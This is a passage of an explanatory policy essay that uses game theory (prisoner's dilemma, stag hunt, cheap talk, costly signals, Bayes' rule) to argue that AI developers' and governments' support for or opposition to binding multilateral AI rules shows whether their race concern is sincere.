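# Support for binding multilateral AI rules as a test of sincere race concern

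## The race argument and the kinds of rule that would answer it

The race argument is the claim that an actor must build artificial intelligence (AI) quickly because competitors will build it anyway. AI companies use it to explain why they move faster than they would like, and governments use it to explain why they regulate those companies lightly. A binding rule, meaning one with legal force and a penalty for breaking it, would restrain a company's rivals too, and so would let the company slow down. Whether the company works for or against such a rule gives outsiders evidence of whether its rivals were the real reason for its speed. The same test applies to a government that points to another government.

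In July 2026, 1,171 employees of several frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, made the race argument in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", referring to the acceleration they expect once AI systems take over AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The word "unilaterally" places the difficulty in slowing down alone, which implies that slowing down together would be easier.

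### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

People who make the race argument may worry about a company in their own country or about a foreign power, and different rules would address each.

The domestic version of the race argument concerns companies under the same government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among American AI leaders that progress might soon demand a slowdown, and that no single company could slow down alone without losing ground. A national law answers this version because it binds every developer in the country, so none falls behind another by obeying. The companies could in principle make a pact without a law, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, a signatory quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open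 Letter*, listed antitrust among the difficulties. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

In the international version of the race argument, the rival is another country, which for Americans nearly always means China. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects examples from US officials. The White House's AI Action Plan opens with the premise that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance". Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "alignment" means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lobbyists used the same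 reasoning to support a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI.

A developer that cites only American rivals as its reason to race cannot use that argument to oppose a US law that covers all of them. If it also cites China, it can oppose the law without contradicting itself, because a US law does not restrain a laboratory in Beijing. Only a multilateral rule, one that binds competitors in more than one country, would answer that objection, and a treaty that included China would do so. Such a rule needs some form of verification so that each side can check that the other obeys.

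The two versions overlap in practice, because a country with a lead can give up some of it to slow down. Amodei thinks that a coordinated slowdown could give safety researchers an extra year or two without the United States losing its lead. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, disagrees. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, that the American lead over China is far shorter than that, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. How much a national law can achieve depends a good deal on who is right about the time required.

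Arbel and Tokson reject the international version. They argue that a race needs a finish line and AI competition has none. They also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up tends to speed up its competitors too. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which appeared in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. They add that race policy can put real pressure on developers or give them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Even if they are right about the race, the test still applies because it concerns belief, and people can sincerely believe in a race that does not exist.

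Where a developer has its headquarters largely determines which government can bind it most directly. The main developers are:

- OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT: San Francisco.
- Anthropic, maker of Claude: San Francisco.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory: London, with its parent company in Mountain View, California.
- Meta, owner of Facebook: Menlo Park, California.
- SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI: Starbase, Texas.
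- DeepSeek: Hangzhou, China.
- Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models: Beijing.

A US federal law could cover all the American companies, and Google DeepMind through its parent, but it would do little to control how DeepSeek or Moonshot AI trains models in China.

### Pacing and recursive self-improvement

Much of the 2026 debate is about pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, without stopping its development. As Amodei describes it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares this to "flattening the curve" and contrasts it with a pause, which halts progress and may resume it later in a worse position. Leicht also complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. A developer can endorse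 pacing in general without endorsing any particular rule, so the test needs a specific rule whose text the developer can support or oppose.

The main reason for the sudden interest is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. According to Axios, Claude was by then writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. In September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

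Recursive self-improvement strengthens both the case for slowing down and the case for racing. If each generation of AI speeds up the next, a small lead could grow into a large one. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could create a durable advantage, but they doubt that the returns would be exponential, and they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the bottlenecks.

### The ladder of instruments

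"Regulation" covers instruments that differ greatly in how much they could restrain a rival. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and gives the usual form of each, though details vary between laws and proposals.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Companies that choose to sign | Nobody with legal power | Bad publicity |
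| Transparency law | Large developers in one state or country | A public authority, such as an attorney general | A fine for failing to publish or for false statements |
| Mandatory testing | Developers of the most capable models in one country | A regulator, relying on independent evaluators | A fine or, in some designs, an order blocking the model |
| Licensing | Anyone who wants to train or release a covered model | The authority that grants permission | Penalties for acting without a license, or loss of the license |
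| Capability or speed limit | Every developer at the frontier that the law reaches | A regulator able to see models in development | An order to stop, and a fine |
| Treaty with inspection | States, which then bind their own companies | Inspectors report, and other governments act | Diplomatic pressure or sanctions |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is a recent voluntary commitment that uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies accepted internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The executives at the meeting came from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the AI chipmaker Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) noted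 in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026) summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Voluntary schemes can still be ambitious. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes one in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops certain research and notifies the other developers, who stop related work too. They all resume only after they have analyzed the danger and met safety thresholds. In the wholly voluntary version, only public pressure makes a developer stop. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for something similar in a statement on the New York State Assembly (2026) site. They called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework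 at once.

Transparency laws are legally binding, but they only require disclosure. Several US states now require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. A company can comply fully and still train its next model as fast as before, so these laws do little by themselves to relieve competitive pressure, although they let rivals see more of what the others are doing. Anthropic supported these laws but argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough.

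Anthropic's proposal for a federal law is an example of mandatory testing. According to The Decoder's summary, developers would have six months after the rules take effect to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. False statements would carry civil penalties, and the government could block risky models.

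A power to block is close to licensing, in which a company needs an authority's permission before it trains or releases a model. If the authority does nothing, the model goes ahead under a blocking power but waits under licensing. Licensing therefore depends more on the authority's competence and speed. It also requires deciding who needs a license. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted strict international oversight of the most capable projects but no "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below a significant capability threshold.

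Capability and speed limits restrict AI progress itself, and the proposals measure that progress differently. The same OpenAI authors suggested in 2023 that the growth of frontier capability might be limited to a certain rate per year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman proposed limits in November 2026 on how far AI may exceed people, with safeguards in place before each step up. Amodei's speed limit is a fixed waiting period before a new frontier model can be used to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, puts the wait at 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law and at 14 days in the version Anthropic has adopted on its own. A rule's content and its force can therefore vary separately. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the content of a speed limit, but it is voluntary and binds no competitor.

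Every instrument short of a treaty loses some or all of its force at a national border. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, ranging from risk assessment to speed limits and pacing, but leaves China to a separate step, in which the United States pursues international coordination while keeping its export controls.

### What the International Atomic Energy Agency can and cannot do

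Proposals for an AI treaty often invoke the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2023, OpenAI proposed "something like an IAEA", an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*, a country declares the type, quantity, location and use of its nuclear material, and the agency then verifies the declaration independently. States accept these checks, called safeguards, by signing an agreement, as the IAEA's *Safeguards explained* sets out, and the agency draws conclusions each year. Article XII of the IAEA's statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the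 Board of Governors. The board calls on the state to put the breach right and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

After that the agency can do little by itself. If the state still does not comply, the board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The agency can also suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges. It cannot force its way into a site or shut down a plant. Stronger measures are up to the Security Council and individual governments.

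Iran has tested those limits for two decades. The board found it in non-compliance in September 2005. The Security Council then adopted a series of resolutions, but Iran did not follow most of their provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). A 2015 agreement with six powers added further restrictions and monitoring. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, while official reports still showed Iran meeting its terms, and Iran began exceeding the restrictions the following year. The board found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2025. Since American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the agency has carried out almost no safeguards work there.

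The analogy with AI is also loose because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains the ban the agency checks, requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty meant to address the race between the United States and China would have to put inspectors inside the two countries that are ahead.

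## Why a developer that races reluctantly should want rules for everyone

Whether a developer should welcome rules as intrusive as inspection depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes of a race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents such a ranking by giving each outcome a number, called a payoff. A higher payoff means the developer prefers that outcome after weighing everything it cares about, including profit, influence, national security and the chance of a catastrophe.

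### A race between two developers

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because the race is dangerous and neither gains on the other. Game theorists label these payoffs T (the temptation to race alone), R (the reward for joint restraint), P (the punishment of a joint race) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for holding back alone). The numbers are illustrative, and most of what follows depends only on their order.

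| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Without a rule, A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same goes for B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

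Now suppose a law subtracts a penalty from the payoff of any developer that races. If the penalty is larger than 1 and always follows a breach, A does better by holding back whatever B does. (The penalty has to be larger if only some offenders are caught.) Both developers then hold back and get 3 each, a gain of R − P, or 2 points. The law removes A's chance of getting 4, but A would not have gotten 4 anyway, because B would have raced.

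A developer that says "I must race because they do" is making two claims. The first is that racing beats holding back when the rival races, or P > S. Almost anyone in a race can say that truthfully, including someone who enjoys racing. Anthropic made this claim when it dropped a safety guarantee for new models. According to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), the company said it saw little sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors pressed ahead.

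The other claim is that the speaker would rather nobody raced than that everyone did, or R > P. The sentence works as an excuse only if this is true, because otherwise the developer would be content with the race as it is. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI asserted R > P on behalf of every player when he told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Someone who believes that R > P has a reason to support a law if doing so can replace P with R.

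The post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that an enforced agreement would leave every participant better off than the race, even commercially. It reasons that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so the returns to racing shrink while the spending keeps growing. The post proposes a US–Chinese limit on new data-center capacity, measured in gigawatts. It accepts that a slowdown would probably bring a stock market correction, but expects a worse one later if the spending continues. If the post is right, R > P holds even for a developer that cares only about money. But a company that expects to outlast its rivals' spending might disagree, so the safety argument is more general.

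### Schelling's hockey helmets

The best-known example of people who want a rule but will not act on it alone comes from ice hockey. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) quoted a *Newsweek* article about the reaction to Boston Bruins player Teddy Green's brain injury. One player called it "foolish not to wear a helmet" but didn't wear one because the other players didn't. If the league required helmets, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind." Another player, Don Awrey, was so shaken by Green's injury that he announced he would start wearing a helmet, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers could see he had not.

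A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which helps his team. Once everyone plays without one, the advantage cancels out and only the danger remains. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), written when Schelling won the Nobel Prize in economics, players almost always favor a helmet rule when they vote in secret. The column cites no particular ballot, and Schelling's paper includes the player's remark but no vote, so the ballot is better treated as an illustration than as data.

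A general lesson of the column is that inferring what people value from what they choose, as economists often do, goes wrong when the reward depends on doing better than others. A player who wants helmets for everyone and a player who wants them for no one will both play without one until there is a rule, so only their votes on the rule tell them apart. Similarly, a developer's position on a rule for all developers is better evidence of whether it likes the race than its speed, which is weak evidence.

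Other parts of the example fit AI less well. A hockey league can bind every team that plays in it, but no institution has that authority over the United States and China. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that international restraint is a harder problem than domestic regulation. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

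Compliance is also much easier to see in hockey. Schelling assumed that people could observe one another's choices and warned that this was "often an especially easy" case. A developer can train a model for months before outsiders know about it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. In this model, if a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and pacing becomes harder to sustain.

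Schelling's players were also identical, but AI developers differ. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries of unequal strength that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. Under some parameter values, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. An AI rule can therefore burden the leader and the laggard very differently, whereas a helmet rule burdens every player about equally.

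The case for a rule is stronger in AI. A player without a helmet mostly risks his own head, but a developer that loses control of a superintelligent system also endangers its rival. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model by Roussel and colleagues, calls this a "public cost". A developer that takes the risk seriously therefore has reason to want the rule both because it removes the pressure on the developer to cut corners and because its rival will cut fewer.

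### The race as a stag hunt

Some writers think that the prisoner's dilemma makes the situation look worse than it is. In the table above, a developer races even when it knows that its rival will hold back. But if racing alone is dangerous enough, R is larger than T and the developer does better to hold back too, because racing could destroy it along with everyone else.

If the payoffs change so that joint restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone.

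| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A's best choice now is to match B, holding back if B does and racing if B races. Both outcomes are stable, and both players prefer the one in which they hold back. A therefore needs assurance, meaning good reason to expect that B will hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Penalties still help, and they can be smaller. A penalty of 0.5 that is certain to be imposed lowers that threshold to 25%, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the same penalty wouldn't change A's choice, however much A trusted B.

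*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates when one game changes into the other. Let the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence be worth zero, W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and p the probability that the winner's system causes one. Racing against a rival who holds back is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, which falls below zero once p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. It does not depend on how bad losing the race would be. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

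A model published by RAND, an American research organization, has a similar dividing line. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country can proceed at a baseline speed or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. Let G be how much more coming first is worth than coming second, x the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, and c the harm each country suffers if either accelerates. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − x)G and loses c. If G is 8 points and x is one in four, the gain is 2 points, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 2, and mutual caution is stable when c is above 2.

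In an example from Carlsmith, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. There is a strong argument for rushing if the rival is rushing too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which can easily seem too great a risk to take for a better position afterwards.

Companies might even manage this without a government. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely the further AI capability gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms can only end up racing, and if it is high, they can only end up pacing. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, as in a stag hunt.

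The test still works if the race is a stag hunt, because developers still prefer mutual restraint (R) to a mutual race (P). A binding rule gives them the outcome they most want and takes away the freedom to race alone, which they do not want to use. Opposition is therefore harder to explain than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rule stops a developer from gaining by racing alone. A developer could reply that mutual assurance would be enough without a binding rule. That is a fair objection to penalties, but it commits the developer to supporting whatever would provide the assurance, such as inspections. Schelling made the same point about weapons, arguing that reliable checks could help even where nobody could ban the weapons themselves.

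### Willing racers and lead-keeping racers

So far both players have been reluctant racers, meaning that they prefer restraint by all to racing by all. A willing racer has the opposite preference, P > R. Game theorists call a contest between two willing racers "Deadlock". *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind for each round of its game: 2.4 for racing alone, 2 when both race, 1 when both play safe and 0.6 for playing safe alone. Two racers do better than two cautious players in any single round, but they do worse over the whole game once the maximum risk that racers accumulate passes about 13%.

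A developer that races willingly may sincerely believe that the dangers are small and that AI will soon cure diseases and make everyone richer. Someone who believes this has good reason to prefer a fast race to a slow one. Carlsmith notes that actors who do not believe in the risk would refuse even a regime in which everyone slowed down.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that care only about profit can avoid the disaster risk if both pace themselves to match safety research, but they give up some growth. Suppose that racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and that safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. Pacing then reduces growth by 5 percentage points a year, so the firms prefer it only if racing carries an average disaster risk above roughly 5% a year. Two firms with the same business can therefore disagree about whether to pace because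 they estimate the risk differently.

Another kind of player, the lead-keeping racer, fears one particular rival and would accept restraint only if it stayed ahead of that rival. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in a race to AGI with China (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Under his plan, the United States would win first and then impose its preferred safety regime on Beijing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this "a tall order". The plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war before the United States got there, and that an American monopoly would not empower a dictator at home. Even so, a person can hold Aschenbrenner's view honestly, though they fear something different from what a reluctant racer fears.

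We can compare the three by considering a player who is currently ahead and distinguishing a rule that preserves its lead from one that lets the rival catch up.

| Outcome for the player in front | Reluctant racer | Lead-keeping racer | Willing racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both hold back and the lead remains | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Both hold back and the rival draws level | 2 | 1 | 1 |
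| Both race | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforced rules it would accept | Either kind of joint restraint | Only restraint that keeps its lead | None that slows it down |

The reluctant, lead-keeping and willing racers all rank holding back alone as the worst outcome, so each can truthfully say that it would lose too much by slowing down unless others do too. All three can also be sincerely concerned about "the race", but for different reasons. The reluctant racer thinks racing itself is dangerous, the lead-keeping racer thinks a particular rival would be dangerous if it won, and the willing racer only wants not to lose. A willing racer would also support a rule that bound its rivals and left it free, and might accept one that put almost no burden on it. Support for a weak rule therefore does little to distinguish a willing racer from the other two.

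A rule that preserves an American lead keeps China in second place, so China will agree only if it prefers second place to continued racing. If both sides insist on leading, no rule satisfies them both, and they race even though each sincerely fears the other. An outsider can still learn something about either government's sincerity from the terms it offers and from whether its rival could conceivably accept them.

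A preference for rules that bind everyone is a weaker reason to oppose domestic law. A developer that fears China, but not its American competitors, has no reason to oppose a US law unless the law would make the country lose its lead. If the developer objects on those grounds, it has to say how much the law would shrink the lead.

### When opposition to a rule counts against the race argument

Opposing a rule contradicts the race argument only if the rule would really have replaced a joint race with joint restraint.

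A reluctant racer will want a rule only if it covers the rivals the developer fears. Otherwise the developer is being offered S, restraint while its rivals race, which even the most reluctant racer will turn down. But the rule may not have to cover everybody. Schelling defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members gain from restraint even if nobody outside the group joins. In some cases, restraint by the largest developers would remove enough danger to be worthwhile even if others raced on, but in others it would fail, as in whaling, where enough unrestrained ships can ruin the stock however careful the rest are. Whether a US law would be worthwhile without China depends largely on how much of the American lead a slowdown would use up, which Amodei and Lifland disagree about.

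The rule also has to be enforced well enough to change what rivals do. In a prisoner's dilemma, if a reluctant racer thinks its rivals will cheat unnoticed, it expects to receive S again. In a stag hunt, inspections that show the others are complying may be enough.

The rule's burdens also matter. With the payoffs in the first table, joint restraint is worth 2 points more than the race, so a reluctant racer should accept a rule whose burdens come to less than 2 points and may refuse one whose burdens are greater. Paperwork is a small part of these burdens. Carlsmith supports restraint in principle, but worries that an international regime could concentrate power, make countries share valuable algorithms or give ground to authoritarian governments. Someone who shares those worries can reject a particular treaty and still want the race to stop.

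Finally, the rule must not itself decide who wins. A leader that dislikes the race may still oppose a limit that stops it while a laggard catches up. For the same reason, support for a rule doesn't always show reluctance to race. A rule that only the largest company could afford to obey would bring that company close to T, the outcome in which it runs alone, so the company would support the rule even if it were a willing racer. Schelling warned that the people organizing a joint rule may turn out to be "conspirators organizing a monopoly".

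If all these conditions hold, a developer that opposes the rule prefers racing to restraint, whatever it has said about its competitors. The conditions must hold in the developer's honest judgment, which outsiders cannot observe directly, but they can check its objections. A developer that rejects a bill because it omits China should support a version that includes China. One that objects to the cost should be able to name a cheaper version it would accept. If the developer raises a new objection to each amended version, its stated reasons become hard to believe.

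### If AI is not a race

Several writers argue that AI development is not a race, so such rules would have no race to stop. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points to electricity, cars and computers, which made some inventors and founders rich but did not let any country rule the others. Every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. According to the essay, AI would be like nuclear weapons only if a system could improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months became overwhelming overnight.

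Arbel and Tokson add that no military lead in AI would last unless the winner used it to conquer or cripple the loser. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads rest on factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy than software. They also think talk of a race can create one, since each country's investment looks like a threat to the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were free to download.

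If these writers are right, S is higher than the race argument assumes. If S is 2 rather than 0 in the first table, a developer facing a racing rival gets 2 by holding back and 1 by racing. It could then slow down without waiting for a law, and if it didn't, it would need to explain why. The best excuse for opposing domestic rules would also fail, because the US would give up little of lasting value by passing a law that did not cover China.

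This helps less with competition between companies, which can lose customers even if the race has no finish line. Arbel and Tokson themselves cite evidence that users switch between models based on cost and convenience. The domestic version of the test therefore changes little.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races* poses a dilemma for people who believe that countries are racing to build AI. If AI is an ordinary technology, a delay of a year or two will not let China dominate the world. If AI can improve itself overnight, its makers will have no time to check that it still does what they want, and the danger will be at its greatest. People who think the race is decisive because AI could improve itself that quickly should be the strongest supporters of a treaty that includes China, unless they also expect to keep control of what they build.

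## How much a company's stated position reveals

A company gives up almost nothing by supporting an AI treaty while no government is drafting one. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, proposed an IAEA-style agency in 2023. Altman proposed another in July 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a US-led forum to certify countries, companies and safety standards. No such agency was created between the two proposals, so OpenAI never had to admit an inspector or hold back a model because of one. A company that opposed inspections could have made the same proposals and been no worse off.

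### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it neither burdens the sender nor commits them to anything. A listener can still learn from cheap talk, depending on what the sender wants the listener to believe. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Her employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can take her word. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

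A company explaining why it races is in much the same position as Sally when she wants the better-paid job. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A company has an obvious motive to say "we race only because our rivals do", whether or not it is true, because that sounds better to regulators, recruits and the public than "we race because we want to".

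Speaker and listener may also have partly overlapping interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker then reveals the truth only roughly, and that the listener can learn more when their preferences are closer. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a version that is easy to calculate. Suppose a company's worry about the race lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the company wants the public to think it is 0.1 more worried than it is. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the public's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

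Under those assumptions, the public can learn at most whether the company's worry is above or below 0.3. The public puts it at 0.65, the middle of the upper range, if the company says "very worried", and at 0.15 if it says "not very worried". A company whose worry is 0.25 would like the public to believe 0.35, and 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, so it says "not very worried". The public couldn't trust finer distinctions because companies would exaggerate. If a company wants to seem at least 0.25 more worried than it is, the public learns nothing from what it says.

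### Costly signals

An action can be more convincing than words if it is harder for an insincere speaker than for a sincere one. Spence (1973) worked this out for education in *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart when hiring. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if he studied, so he skips it and takes 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 if she studies, so she does, and employers can tell the two groups apart.

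The example works only if employers ask for between 1 and 2 units. If they ask for less, everyone studies, and if they ask for more, nobody does. AI rules have a similar middle range. If a rule is mild enough for every company to accept, or too harsh for any to accept, they all respond the same way.

To be informative, a signal must also burden some senders more than others. Spence points out that if education were equally burdensome for both groups, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Support for a binding rule can separate reluctant racers from willing ones because the rule is worth more to the reluctant. Suppose a reluctant racer gains 2 points if a bill becomes law, a willing racer loses 1, and either earns 0.05 points of goodwill by supporting it. If a company's support raises the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, a willing racer expects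 to lose 0.1 points and gain 0.05, so it doesn't support the bill. If its support raises the chance by only 1 percentage point, the expected loss is 0.01 and the willing racer benefits from supporting the bill. A company that endorses an agency that is still a distant prospect likewise gets the goodwill while barely changing the chance that anything happens.

In a 2023 brief, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four types: public promises that tie the sender's hands, costs borne at the start, costs spread over time, and upfront costs that can be recovered later. Its examples include commitments to test models, registration requirements for algorithms, continuing verification, and investment in making AI systems easier to interpret. Endorsing an international agency ties a company's hands only weakly, because the company would be embarrassed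 only if it backed away from a real proposal.

### A worked example in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. In this example, a sincere company really is a reluctant racer, and an insincere one only claims to be. All the rates are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are sincere. Ninety of the sincere companies and 70 of the insincere ones endorse a general international agency, so an endorsement raises the probability that a company is sincere from 50% to about 56% (90/160). Later, a costly bill comes close to passing, and 60 sincere companies and 15 insincere ones back it, so support for the bill raises the probability from 50% to 80% (60/75). The other 125 companies oppose the bill, and 40 of them are sincere, so opposition lowers the probability to 32%.

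If p is the starting probability that a company is sincere, a the share of sincere companies that take a position and b the share of insincere ones that do, the probability after the company takes that position is pa/(pa + (1 − p)b). For a given p, this depends only on the ratio of a to b, which is about 1.3 for the agency and 4 for the bill. If only 6% of sincere companies and 1.5% of insincere ones backed the bill, support would still raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

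If endorsements were pure cheap talk and every company wanted the credit, a and b would be equal and the probability that an endorser is sincere would stay at 50%. The example uses 90% and 70% partly because, as Farrell and Rabin note, people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. Declining to endorse the agency is more informative here than endorsing it. Ten sincere companies and 30 insincere ones decline, so the probability that a company that declines is sincere falls to 25%.

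The next table varies the assumptions about the bill.

| Assumptions | Probability of sincerity after support | After opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Original example: 60% of sincere and 15% of insincere companies back the bill | 80% | 32% |
| Everyone expects the bill to fail, so 45% of insincere companies back it | 57% | 42% |
| The bill is badly drafted, so only 30% of sincere companies back it | 67% | 45% |
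| Original rates, but the observer starts at 20% | 50% | 11% |
| Original rates, but the observer starts at 80% | 94% | 65% |

Supporting a bill that everyone expects to fail reveals almost as little as endorsing the agency. Bad drafting weakens the evidence from both support and opposition, moving each result about 13 percentage points back towards 50%. The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate, so a skeptic who began at 20% and an admirer who began at 80% can both reason correctly from the same vote and still disagree about the company.

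Several observations can be combined if each adds independent evidence. A company that endorses the agency and then opposes the bill ends up at about 38%, so the endorsement offsets little of the effect of opposing the bill. Six independent endorsements would count for slightly more than supporting the bill once. In practice, six endorsements by one company are far from independent, since whatever led it to make the first probably led it to make the others.

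The example also leaves out companies that stay neutral. Suppose 25% of each group does so, while 15% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones oppose the bill outright. The probability that a company is sincere then stays at 50% if it is neutral and falls to 20% if it opposes the bill.

### Features that make a position informative
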